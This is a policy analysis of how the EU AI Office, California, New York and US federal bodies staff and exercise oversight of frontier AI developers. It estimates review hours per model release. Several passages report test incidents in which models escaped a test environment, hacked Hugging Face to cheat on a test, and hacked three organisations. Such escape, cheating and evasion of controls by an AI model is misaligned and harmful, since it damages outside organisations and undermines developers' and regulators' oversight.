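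The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into something very like a safety management system. Companies choose whether to sign it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent developer that hasn't signed. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way, and can expect more requests for information.

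Signatories with systemic-risk models write a safety framework, which sets out how they will look for dangers, how much risk they will accept and what they will do as their models become more capable. For each model they also write a report that applies the framework, gives the test results and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report resembles a British offshore safety case, except that the company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to accept its argument. Under the Code, the report is due by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and the full report up to 15 working days later.

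Signatories to the Code also promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the company, to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include staff who can challenge decisions, pay that doesn't reward excessive risk-taking, and managers who act on concerns employees report.

Responsibilities are the easiest of these promises to check, because an official can compare a list of them with an organisation chart in an hour. Resources are harder, because the official would want to know how much computing time the safety testers asked for before a release and how much they got. Culture is the hardest, because employees may guess what answers the company wants in a staff survey. It would be better to find a few cases where a tester wanted to delay a release and follow the messages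 and decisions that came afterwards, though two officials might still disagree about what they had read. In the small American study of auditors described earlier, employee participation was one of the topics on which the two assessors agreed least.

### What the office's powers can reveal

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel developers to cooperate. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents aren't enough or to investigate a systemic risk. The evaluators can use the company's programming interface or the source code. The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

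These powers answer the four inspection questions unevenly:

| Power | Does the document exist? | Does it meet the rule? | Do people follow it? | Does it control the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Yes | Yes | Partly, from logs and internal records | Only on the company's own evidence |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | No | Partly | Very little | Partly, for dangers that show up in tests |
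| Interviews with staff | No | Partly | Yes, if staff speak freely | Sometimes |

Evaluation lets AI Office staff safely provoke the dangerous behavior they are checking for, whereas chemical inspectors can't overfill a distillation tower to see whether it explodes. An official can try a thousand times to make a model explain how to build a weapon. This testing may still miss dangers that appear only when the model works for days with access to other computers. Testing also doesn't show how well the company protects the model's files from theft. To check that, officials would need to examine the company's computer systems and talk to the people who run them, but Articles 91 to 93 contain no right to enter its premises.

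Article 93 lets the AI Office act on what it finds. It can require a company to comply with the rules or reduce a risk, and in the worst case to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it. If the company offers suitable commitments first, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3 percent ceiling to those failures too.)

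Cal/OSHA would have had trouble ordering Chevron to act on its own metallurgists' advice, because the rules did not require safeguards to be effective. The AI Office has a stronger legal position, at least for models on the market. It has less power before a release, because developers do not need its permission to release a model.

### The first cases

In a published set of answers, the AI Office called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients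 and two sets of questions, one on safety and the other on copyright and transparency.

The AI Office put questions to more than 30 companies within a month, whereas OSHA would need decades to visit every plant under the PSM standard. But written questions are mostly useful for checking whether documents exist and meet the rules. Staff also have to read the replies, and at 100 hours each, 30 replies would take 3,000 hours, or two people's work for a year.

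By then the office had two accidents to deal with. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that they used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who led its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post.

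An inspector could have asked OpenAI the four questions about its test environment. The company could have sent its written rules for isolating a model, and an official could have compared them with the Code. Network records might have shown whether engineers followed the rules for this test. Only a security specialist who knew both the network and what the new models could do could have judged whether the isolation would hold. OpenAI had such people and its environment still failed, so an inspector might well have missed the flaw. An inspector could more easily have asked what would happen if a model did get out, who would notice, and how quickly.

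The AI Office sent the two companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). These are good questions, especially the one about what changed afterwards, because it tests whether management learns from an accident, which a model evaluation can't do.

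The Commission's public statements have gone further than its formal action. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

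This isn't slow by the Commission's standards. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year.

The law may be a bigger obstacle than staffing in these two cases. The AI Act exempts research, and the models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such failures. If it doesn't, more officials would not help. Contra Costa County's engineers had a similar problem before the Richmond fire, when the rules they enforced required Chevron only to list its safeguards.

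### How many people do this work

Published staff numbers for the AI Office differ, mostly because they cover different groups at different times. The Commission announced in May 2024 that the office would start work with more than 140 employees, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). That December, Axel Voss, a German MEP who worked on the Act, counted about 85 in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024).

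The European Commission's page *European AI Office* lists more than 125 employees. The page mentions an event in May 2026, but journalists were already using the same figure in autumn 2025, so the Commission may have updated the text without updating the number. Before the new powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told an MEP that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office had therefore taken about two years to reach its announced starting size.

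Most of those employees do other work. The office has six units, and some promote AI in robotics, health care and industry. The safety unit examines the most advanced models, and a second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units' combined staff at 71.

| Date | Staff | What the figure covers | Source |
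|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole office | Voss |
| Before August 2026 | More than 140 | Whole office | Pisonero Hernández |
| Before August 2026 | More than 40 | Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | Safety unit | Stan |
| Around 1 August 2026 | 71 | Safety and compliance units | Politis |

The figures of 36 and "over 40" for the safety unit may differ because staff left, or because only one figure includes temporary experts and support staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times again gave a figure of about 40 in September. If the figure of 71 is right, the compliance unit has about 30 to 35 people.

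Politis reports that the Commission has also advertised contract posts in the two units and expects about 40 to become available during 2027. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News says the office is expanding by 38 people, who will begin monitoring companies. These are probably the same posts, because both reports date from the days before enforcement began. If so, adding both figures to the current total would count the same people twice. Either way, it is too early to include them in that total.

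Some of the new staff will have other duties. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan for 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. Recent amendments to the Act also made the office responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and for those inside very large platforms and search engines. A hiring round of 40 could easily go entirely to that work and leave the safety unit little changed.

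### Pay, delays and part-time experts

AI Office job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are worth more than the same pay taxed at ordinary rates. But technical employees at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures, which is more than eight times the top of the office's range. By comparison, Chevron's staff at Richmond in 2012 earned a little less than twice as much as the state's inspectors.

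California could have closed its pay gap for $2.4 million a year. For the AI Office, raising 40 salaries from $120,000 to $1 million would cost about $35 million, and Transformer puts the office's funding at €46.5 million ($55 million). A levy on developers could cover the raises, but no government is likely to pay officials a million dollars each, so the office has to find people who want the job for reasons other than pay. It has found some, including researchers from Oxford, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute.

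The Commission's hiring rules make this harder than necessary. Recruitment takes several months, and Uuk, who works on EU policy at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Employees must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles and can pay above normal civil service rates. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, 90 of them technical, although it had no AI law to enforce. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute that year.

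Senior posts stayed empty for a long time. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. About 19 months later, around the time enforcement began, the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. The safety unit still had no head in autumn 2025. Inspectors need superiors who will back them against a company's directors, and they are less likely to get that backing when their unit has no head.

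The office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The panel can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, which may lead to an evaluation, and the office can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. This suits expertise that the office needs only occasionally, such as virology, but it adds limited staff time because panel members have other jobs. If each member gave ten eight-hour days a year, the panel would supply 4,800 hours, about as much as three full-time employees.

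### Hours per developer and per release

The staffing formula used earlier for chemical sites also works here, with developers or model releases in place of plants. Suppose that 15 of the 30 or more companies that received letters have systemic-risk models, and that the safety unit has 36 people who each work 1,500 productive hours a year. If they spend half their time examining companies and the other half developing tests, writing guidance and working with other governments, the unit has 27,000 hours a year for oversight.

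That comes to 1,800 hours per developer. Britain's HSE spent roughly 640 to 1,200 hours a year on each refinery, and OSHA spent about 1,000 on a single inspection. If all 30 companies needed the same attention, each would still get 900 hours. By this measure, the AI Office is fairly well staffed.

The comparison is less favorable to the AI Office when the unit of work is a model. A refinery will be mostly the same a year after an inspection, but a developer may replace its best model several times in that year. A developer that released four models every seven weeks would release about 30 a year.

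| Releases per developer per year | Total releases, 15 developers | Hours per release, 36 staff | Hours per release, 56 staff | Hours per release, 160 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 900 | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 90 | 300 | 467 | 1,333 |
| 30 | 450 | 60 | 93 | 267 |

The column for 56 staff assumes that half of the 40 new posts go to the safety unit. The last row is an extreme case, since few developers are likely to keep up that pace all year, and some releases may be smaller or cheaper versions of a model the company has already tested. The Code allows lighter treatment for models that are no more dangerous than an earlier one, but someone still has to check that a new model qualifies.

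Sixty hours might be enough to read a report and send a list of questions. It would not be enough for independent tests, in which officials have to set up the model, design and run tasks, and work out whether a poor result is due to the model's limits or a badly made test. There is no public figure for how long this takes the AI Office. If a serious evaluation takes 1,000 hours, the present unit could do 27 a year, with no time for other work.

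The office could spread the work more sensibly by treating releases as a chemical inspector treats changes to a plant, and examining only a few in depth. At six releases per developer, it could:

- read all 90 model reports at 100 hours each, for 9,000 hours;
- test one release in five, chosen at random, at 1,000 hours each, for 18,000 hours;
- examine how each of the 15 companies manages risk, at 1,000 hours each, for 15,000 hours.

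The total is 42,000 hours, which would take 56 people working half their time on oversight. The present unit has just enough hours for the reading and the testing. It would have none left to examine management, which may be the most useful part, because a finding about how a company decides what to test still applies to the next model. The unit's hours match the reading and testing exactly only because the estimates use round numbers, and doubling the share of time spent on oversight would change the answer. Still, the safety unit seems to be short by tens of people, not hundreds.

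### The call for 160 staff

Critics want a much larger increase. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph agrees that the office has too few people for its mandate. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter. Voss wanted more than 200 people in the safety and compliance units by the end of 2025.

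Voss based that number on the 200 people the Commission had promised to enforce the Digital Services Act and the more than 150 already at Britain's institute. Those figures are reasonable benchmarks for ambition, but they don't measure the AI Office's workload. The British institute does research that a regulator could borrow, and the Digital Services Act covers different companies and tasks.

Neither Christoph nor AI Founders gives a calculation behind the figure of 160. Under the assumptions used above, 160 people would have 120,000 hours for oversight. If the office tested each of 90 releases for 1,000 hours, as well as reading each report and examining each company's management, it would need 114,000 hours, or 152 people. So 160 is about right for a regulator that wants to test every significant model itself, and nearly three times what the sampling plan requires. If each of the 15 developers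 released 30 models a year, testing every model would alone take 600 people.

(The figure of 160 also appears in a different sense. In 2025 the office had about 125 employees and planned to hire 35 more, which would have made 160 across all its units, including those that promote AI in industry.)

In a second open letter, sent to EU leaders in November 2026, Pour Demain and two other organisations argue that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about, for example, how much computing power they used and what their evaluations found. The Boeing 737 MAX case supports this. The FAA didn't learn the result of an alarming simulator test because the people who knew about it worked for Boeing.

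The Commission has answered by citing its new powers and the quality of its staff. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. After this summer, the emphasis on cybersecurity looks sensible. But the reply doesn't show how many people could examine a company's management or judge a claim about biological weapons. According to Uuk, Voss said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He also blamed the Commission's working methods, which extra staff might not change.

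The whistleblower channel that the office opened this summer could make up for some of the staff hours it lacks. The office may learn as much from one message by an employee who knows that managers overruled the safety testers as from months of reading. At Richmond, though, workers told inspectors about the corrosion and nothing came of it. The office needs someone on duty who can tell a serious technical warning from a grievance and has time to follow it up.

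### Whether AI could stretch a small staff

The AI Office might also use AI models for some of the checking. BSEE's staff found copied praise in offshore audits by comparing 50 reports, which a language model could do in minutes. The model could also list every promise in a company's framework and look for matching evidence in each model report. If such tools cut the reading time from 100 hours per report to 25, the office would save 6,750 hours a year. Halving the time for each of 18 evaluations would save another 9,000. The total is more than the 15,000 hours needed to examine management at all 15 developers.

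It is less clear whether models can judge if a safety argument is sound. A tool can detect that a report leaves out a promised test by comparing the report with the company's framework. It is harder to tell whether the tests the company ran are enough to support its conclusion, and human experts may disagree. The office should use a tool's assessment of whether the tests are sufficient only to decide which reports its specialists read first.

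Companies could also exploit a regulator's reliance on AI. A developer can have a model check a draft report, then revise the draft until the model finds nothing wrong. If the AI Office checks the report with the same model, that check will find nothing wrong either. The office would also rely on a product made by a company it oversees, unless it ran a model on its own computers. It could reduce both problems by using several models and keeping its choice of models and instructions secret, as OSHA keeps its current questions secret.

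The office can safely test such tools before it relies on them. Officials could take an old model report, delete the results of one important test or alter a number, and see whether the tool and a human expert each catch the change. A few hundred altered reports would show which kinds of changes the tool misses, and the office could then assign its specialists to look for those.

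## What state and federal authorities in the United States can check

American authorities have fewer powers than the EU's AI Office to examine how AI companies manage risk. No federal law requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to run a safety management system. California and New York laws do, but neither clearly makes an official responsible for judging whether the system works. The federal government has a small testing centre that depends on companies' cooperation, and a voluntary agreement under which six companies will hire their own auditors.

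### California's frameworks and who reads them

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer of such a model with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's files from theft, and how it makes sure that staff carry all this out. The company must review the framework every year and, when it releases a new model, publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

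All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The office must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public, but the law does not require it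 to review the frameworks.

The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from a company that publishes no framework, fails to follow its own, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A false statement is exempt if it was reasonable and made in good faith. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company decides what to promise and can make compliance easy by promising little. The statute requires the framework only to describe how the company "approaches" using third parties, so a company could perhaps comply by writing that it seldom uses them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, however, lists independent assessments among the things a framework must include.

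SB 53 does not specify how many officials should handle the reports or what qualifications they need, and California does not appear to have published a staffing figure for this work. The office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who worked on a long study of the law while at Oxford.

California considered two stricter arrangements, but the final version of SB 53 includes neither. An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have created an expert office, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' yearly certifications and charge them fees, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, the audits would not have begun until 2030,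 to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

### What counts as an incident

Incident reports are the only documents that California's officials must review, but the law defines incidents narrowly. The OpenAI break-in last July might not have qualified. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the break-in fell far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

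The last case SB 53 covers is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute each part of that definition. California also requires its refineries to investigate near misses, but SB 53 doesn't require this of AI developers.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which Chen worked on, recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Including near misses would be an easy way to start. It would give officials more chances to ask what a company changed afterwards, and the answers reveal a good deal about its management.

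### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the law's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

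New York's original RAISE Act bill would have let the state's Attorney General read companies' unredacted safety protocols. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version gives oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. American bank examiners routinely rate a bank's management as well as its finances, so the department has staff who are used to making such judgements, although not about AI.

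Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to make and enforce rules as broad. The department could try to use that power to request internal records, such as a list of times managers overruled safety testers. A company might object that the act requires publication and reporting, and that the department has no authority to add a duty to open company files.

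GovTech reports that the office will "assess" large developers and publish annual reports. If "assess" means judging how developers manage risk, New York will go further than California. But financial regulators also use the word for charging companies the cost of their own supervision, so it may refer to how the office is funded. New York does not appear to have published the office's budget, staff numbers or required expertise. The encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says the first annual report is due in 2028, so outsiders may learn little about the office's work before then.

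| Question | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | Anyone can check online | Anyone can check online; large developers also file a statement with the office |
| Does it meet the rule? | The Attorney General can act if it does not | The office can also make the rule more precise |
| Do people follow it? | The law requires it, but officials learn of failures mainly from incidents and employees | Much the same, unless new rules require internal records |
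| Does it control the hazard? | No official has a duty to decide | Unclear, depending on what "assess" means |

SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Illinois does not appear to have published staffing figures for it either.

### Whether outside readers can replace inspectors

Ziosi and colleagues defend California's approach as "trust but verify". The law leaves companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims.

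Publishing safety frameworks should help a small office a great deal. Unlike a chemical plant's hazard analysis, a framework on a public website can be read by academics, journalists and engineers at rival companies, some of whom know more than any official the state could hire. If a developer commits in its framework to testing whether its models can help someone make biological weapons, then leaves that test out of its report on the next model, anyone who compares the two documents can spot the gap and alert the Attorney General. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A few officials could then spend their time on the complaints that look most serious.

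The argument against relying on outside readers is that they see only what the company chooses to publish. Companies may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, though they must keep the full text for five years. Companies are also unlikely to report that a manager cut a week from the testing schedule. If Chevron had published its 2009 hazard analysis of the Richmond crude unit, an outside corrosion engineer might have noticed that it left out sulphidation. But no outside reader could have known about the warnings from the company's own metallurgists.

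Publication therefore looks like a good substitute for an official who checks whether a document exists and covers the required subjects, but it is a poor substitute for someone who interviews staff and reads internal messages. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system for assessing companies. In a lawsuit, the Attorney General's lawyers could demand internal records, but they would first need a reason to suspect the company. That reason would most likely come from employees, and the state needs someone who can understand what they report.

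### The federal testing centre

The federal government's main group of AI testers works at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and test what their models can do, particularly in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. It also tests foreign models. The description doesn't mention examining how a company manages its risks.

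*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million this year, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and says Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both accounts imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. If the British institute is still about as large as it was in 2025, the US centre probably has fewer than about 80 people, many of whom may not be testers.

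The centre's staff include some of the strongest technical people in Washington, such as Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, but nobody has to act on their findings. The centre had apparently tested the technology days before the administration used export controls against two Anthropic models this summer, but according to Transformer, its results had little influence on the decision. Transformer also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models and credited the American centre with none.

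The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Congressman Khanna (2026) writes that Collin Burns lost the job after four days in April and that Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The halt may not have been complete, because the centre's website lists a 16 June assessment of a Chinese model.

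In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. The critics' case is stronger while the reports stay secret, because outsiders cannot tell whether a finding has changed.

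Congress has discussed increasing the centre's budget. One bill would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules currently allow. Another draft would authorise $100 million, close to what Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. More money would pay for more testers, but to examine management the centre would also need a legal right to see companies' records and interview their staff, which it does not have.

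### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump, who asked the industry for "tremendous self-policing". In December, the companies and the administration's task force set the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor its models' safety and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding".

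Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the standards for internal controls and the first board reviews come in January. The minimum standards are due on January 31, a month after the auditors start, so companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. A company could reasonably hire a cybersecurity firm in December and learn in February that the standards mostly concern how its board makes decisions.

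Qualified auditors may also be scarce. California's legislators once thought the industry needed until 2030 to prepare for annual audits, but the task force gave six large companies less than four weeks. The deadline is easier to meet if the companies only have to sign a contract by then. An accounting firm and a group that tests models for dangerous abilities would do quite different audits, and a company may be free to pick the one it finds more comfortable.

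Nobody has a clear duty to check the auditors. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord. The companies will pick their own auditors, an arrangement that produced many false readings in the Gujarat experiment.

A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would improve on this in some ways. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to tell it about any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. American offshore auditors and British verifiers have no such direct duty. Companies could pay their evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

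That condition would still let a company hire a more lenient evaluator the next year, unless the department assigned the evaluators itself. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects more broadly that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. According to Politico, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe on roughly the scale defined in SB 53.

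Checking the auditors' work would take few people. If each of the six companies has one audit a year, repeating one in five audits would mean about one repeat a year, too few to tell a careless auditor from an unlucky one. A federal team could instead spend 200 hours on each audit, rechecking selected parts. That comes to 1,200 hours a year, less than one full-time job, but the team would need more than one person because no single person would know enough about both biology and computer security. The team would also need the companies' permission to see their records, because the accord has no legal force.

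### Evaluators inside the companies

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, which rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE draft would let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also let the testing centre require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight.

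An evaluator who works at a company every day could learn things that no report contains, such as whether testers get the computing time they request or what happens when a test goes badly the day before a launch. Much of this knowledge will go unused if evaluators only run tests, so their duties should also include sitting in on release decisions and reporting how managers respond to bad results.

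The evaluators would presumably be federal employees, since the draft calls for the government to do the testing itself. If the six companies in the accord each released six models a year, and each evaluation took 1,000 hours, the testing would take 36,000 hours a year, or 24 people. Two more evaluators at each company, to follow how it makes decisions, would bring the total to 36 people. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2025 rate of $318 an hour, their 54,000 hours would cost about $17 million a year, well above CAISSI's normal budget of $10 million. If the companies split the cost, each would pay less than $3 million, which it could easily afford. Testing models before internal use would add to the cost.

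The government would find it harder to hire these people than to fund their posts because, like the AI Office, it can't match the companies' salaries. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, has proposed a possible solution in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The laboratory would be a federally funded research centre, which an outside organisation runs under a government contract. Such centres can usually pay more than the civil service. Their employees are also harder for a new administration to dismiss than a government director, although the government can still end the contract.

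Like resident nuclear inspectors, evaluators inside a company may grow loyal to its staff or hope for a job there. Evaluators who rotated between companies would soon have worked at all six or so of them, and a rule against joining any company they had examined would then shut them out of the best jobs in their field. To get them to accept such a rule, the government would probably have to pay them for a year or two after they left.

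Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, few evaluators would begin work before mid-2028. Until then, the only U.S. laws written specifically for frontier developers would be state laws.

### Hire, share or depend on Washington

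A state can hire enough people to read what companies send it. Suppose ten large developers each release six models a year and send California four confidential summaries. If each transparency report, with the framework behind it, took 100 hours to read and each summary took 20, the 60 reports and 40 summaries would take 6,800 hours a year, which is work for between four and five people. These staff could notice missing tests, follow up employees' complaints and advise the Attorney General. A state with its own staff can also keep working when the federal government loses interest or stops publishing.

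But five people can't cover biological weapons, computer security, model testing and the study of organisations in any depth. A single state would struggle to recruit specialists in all of these fields or to keep them busy. Local governments in California can't fill the gap, because SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A county couldn't write its own rules on this and build a team to enforce them, as Contra Costa County has done for its refineries.

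Pooling staff across states makes more sense for AI than for chemical plants, because the same AI companies publish the same documents in every state. If California, New York and Illinois each employed five readers, ten of the fifteen would mostly repeat the work of the other five. The money for those ten could instead pay for specialists whom all three states need. The federal government already pools experts from defence, energy, health and other agencies in its TRAINS taskforce, which tests models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

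A joint team could start with the published frameworks and transparency reports, but it would need a change in the law, or the companies' consent, to read the confidential reports. California may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That last phrase probably means California's own agencies. The law restricts the summaries about internal use even further, to staff with a specific need to know.

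Relying on federal tests would be the cheapest option for states. The centre has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and no state could easily match that access or its staff's skill. But states have no right to the results, and the public reports they might have used have largely stopped. Even a full set of results would cover only what models can do. States would still have to work out whether managers act on what their own testers find.

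A state that hires its own staff also risks Congress overriding its law. A draft federal bill in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Anthropic's draft would override some of those laws. But the three main bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

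The risk of wasted hiring is a reason for states to start small and share specialists, but a weak reason to hire nobody. Each state needs at least two or three people of its own, because a joint team or a federal laboratory can explain a worrying report but can't bring a case under that state's law. If Congress did override the state laws, the federal government would immediately need experienced evaluators, and the states' specialists would be among the few in the country.
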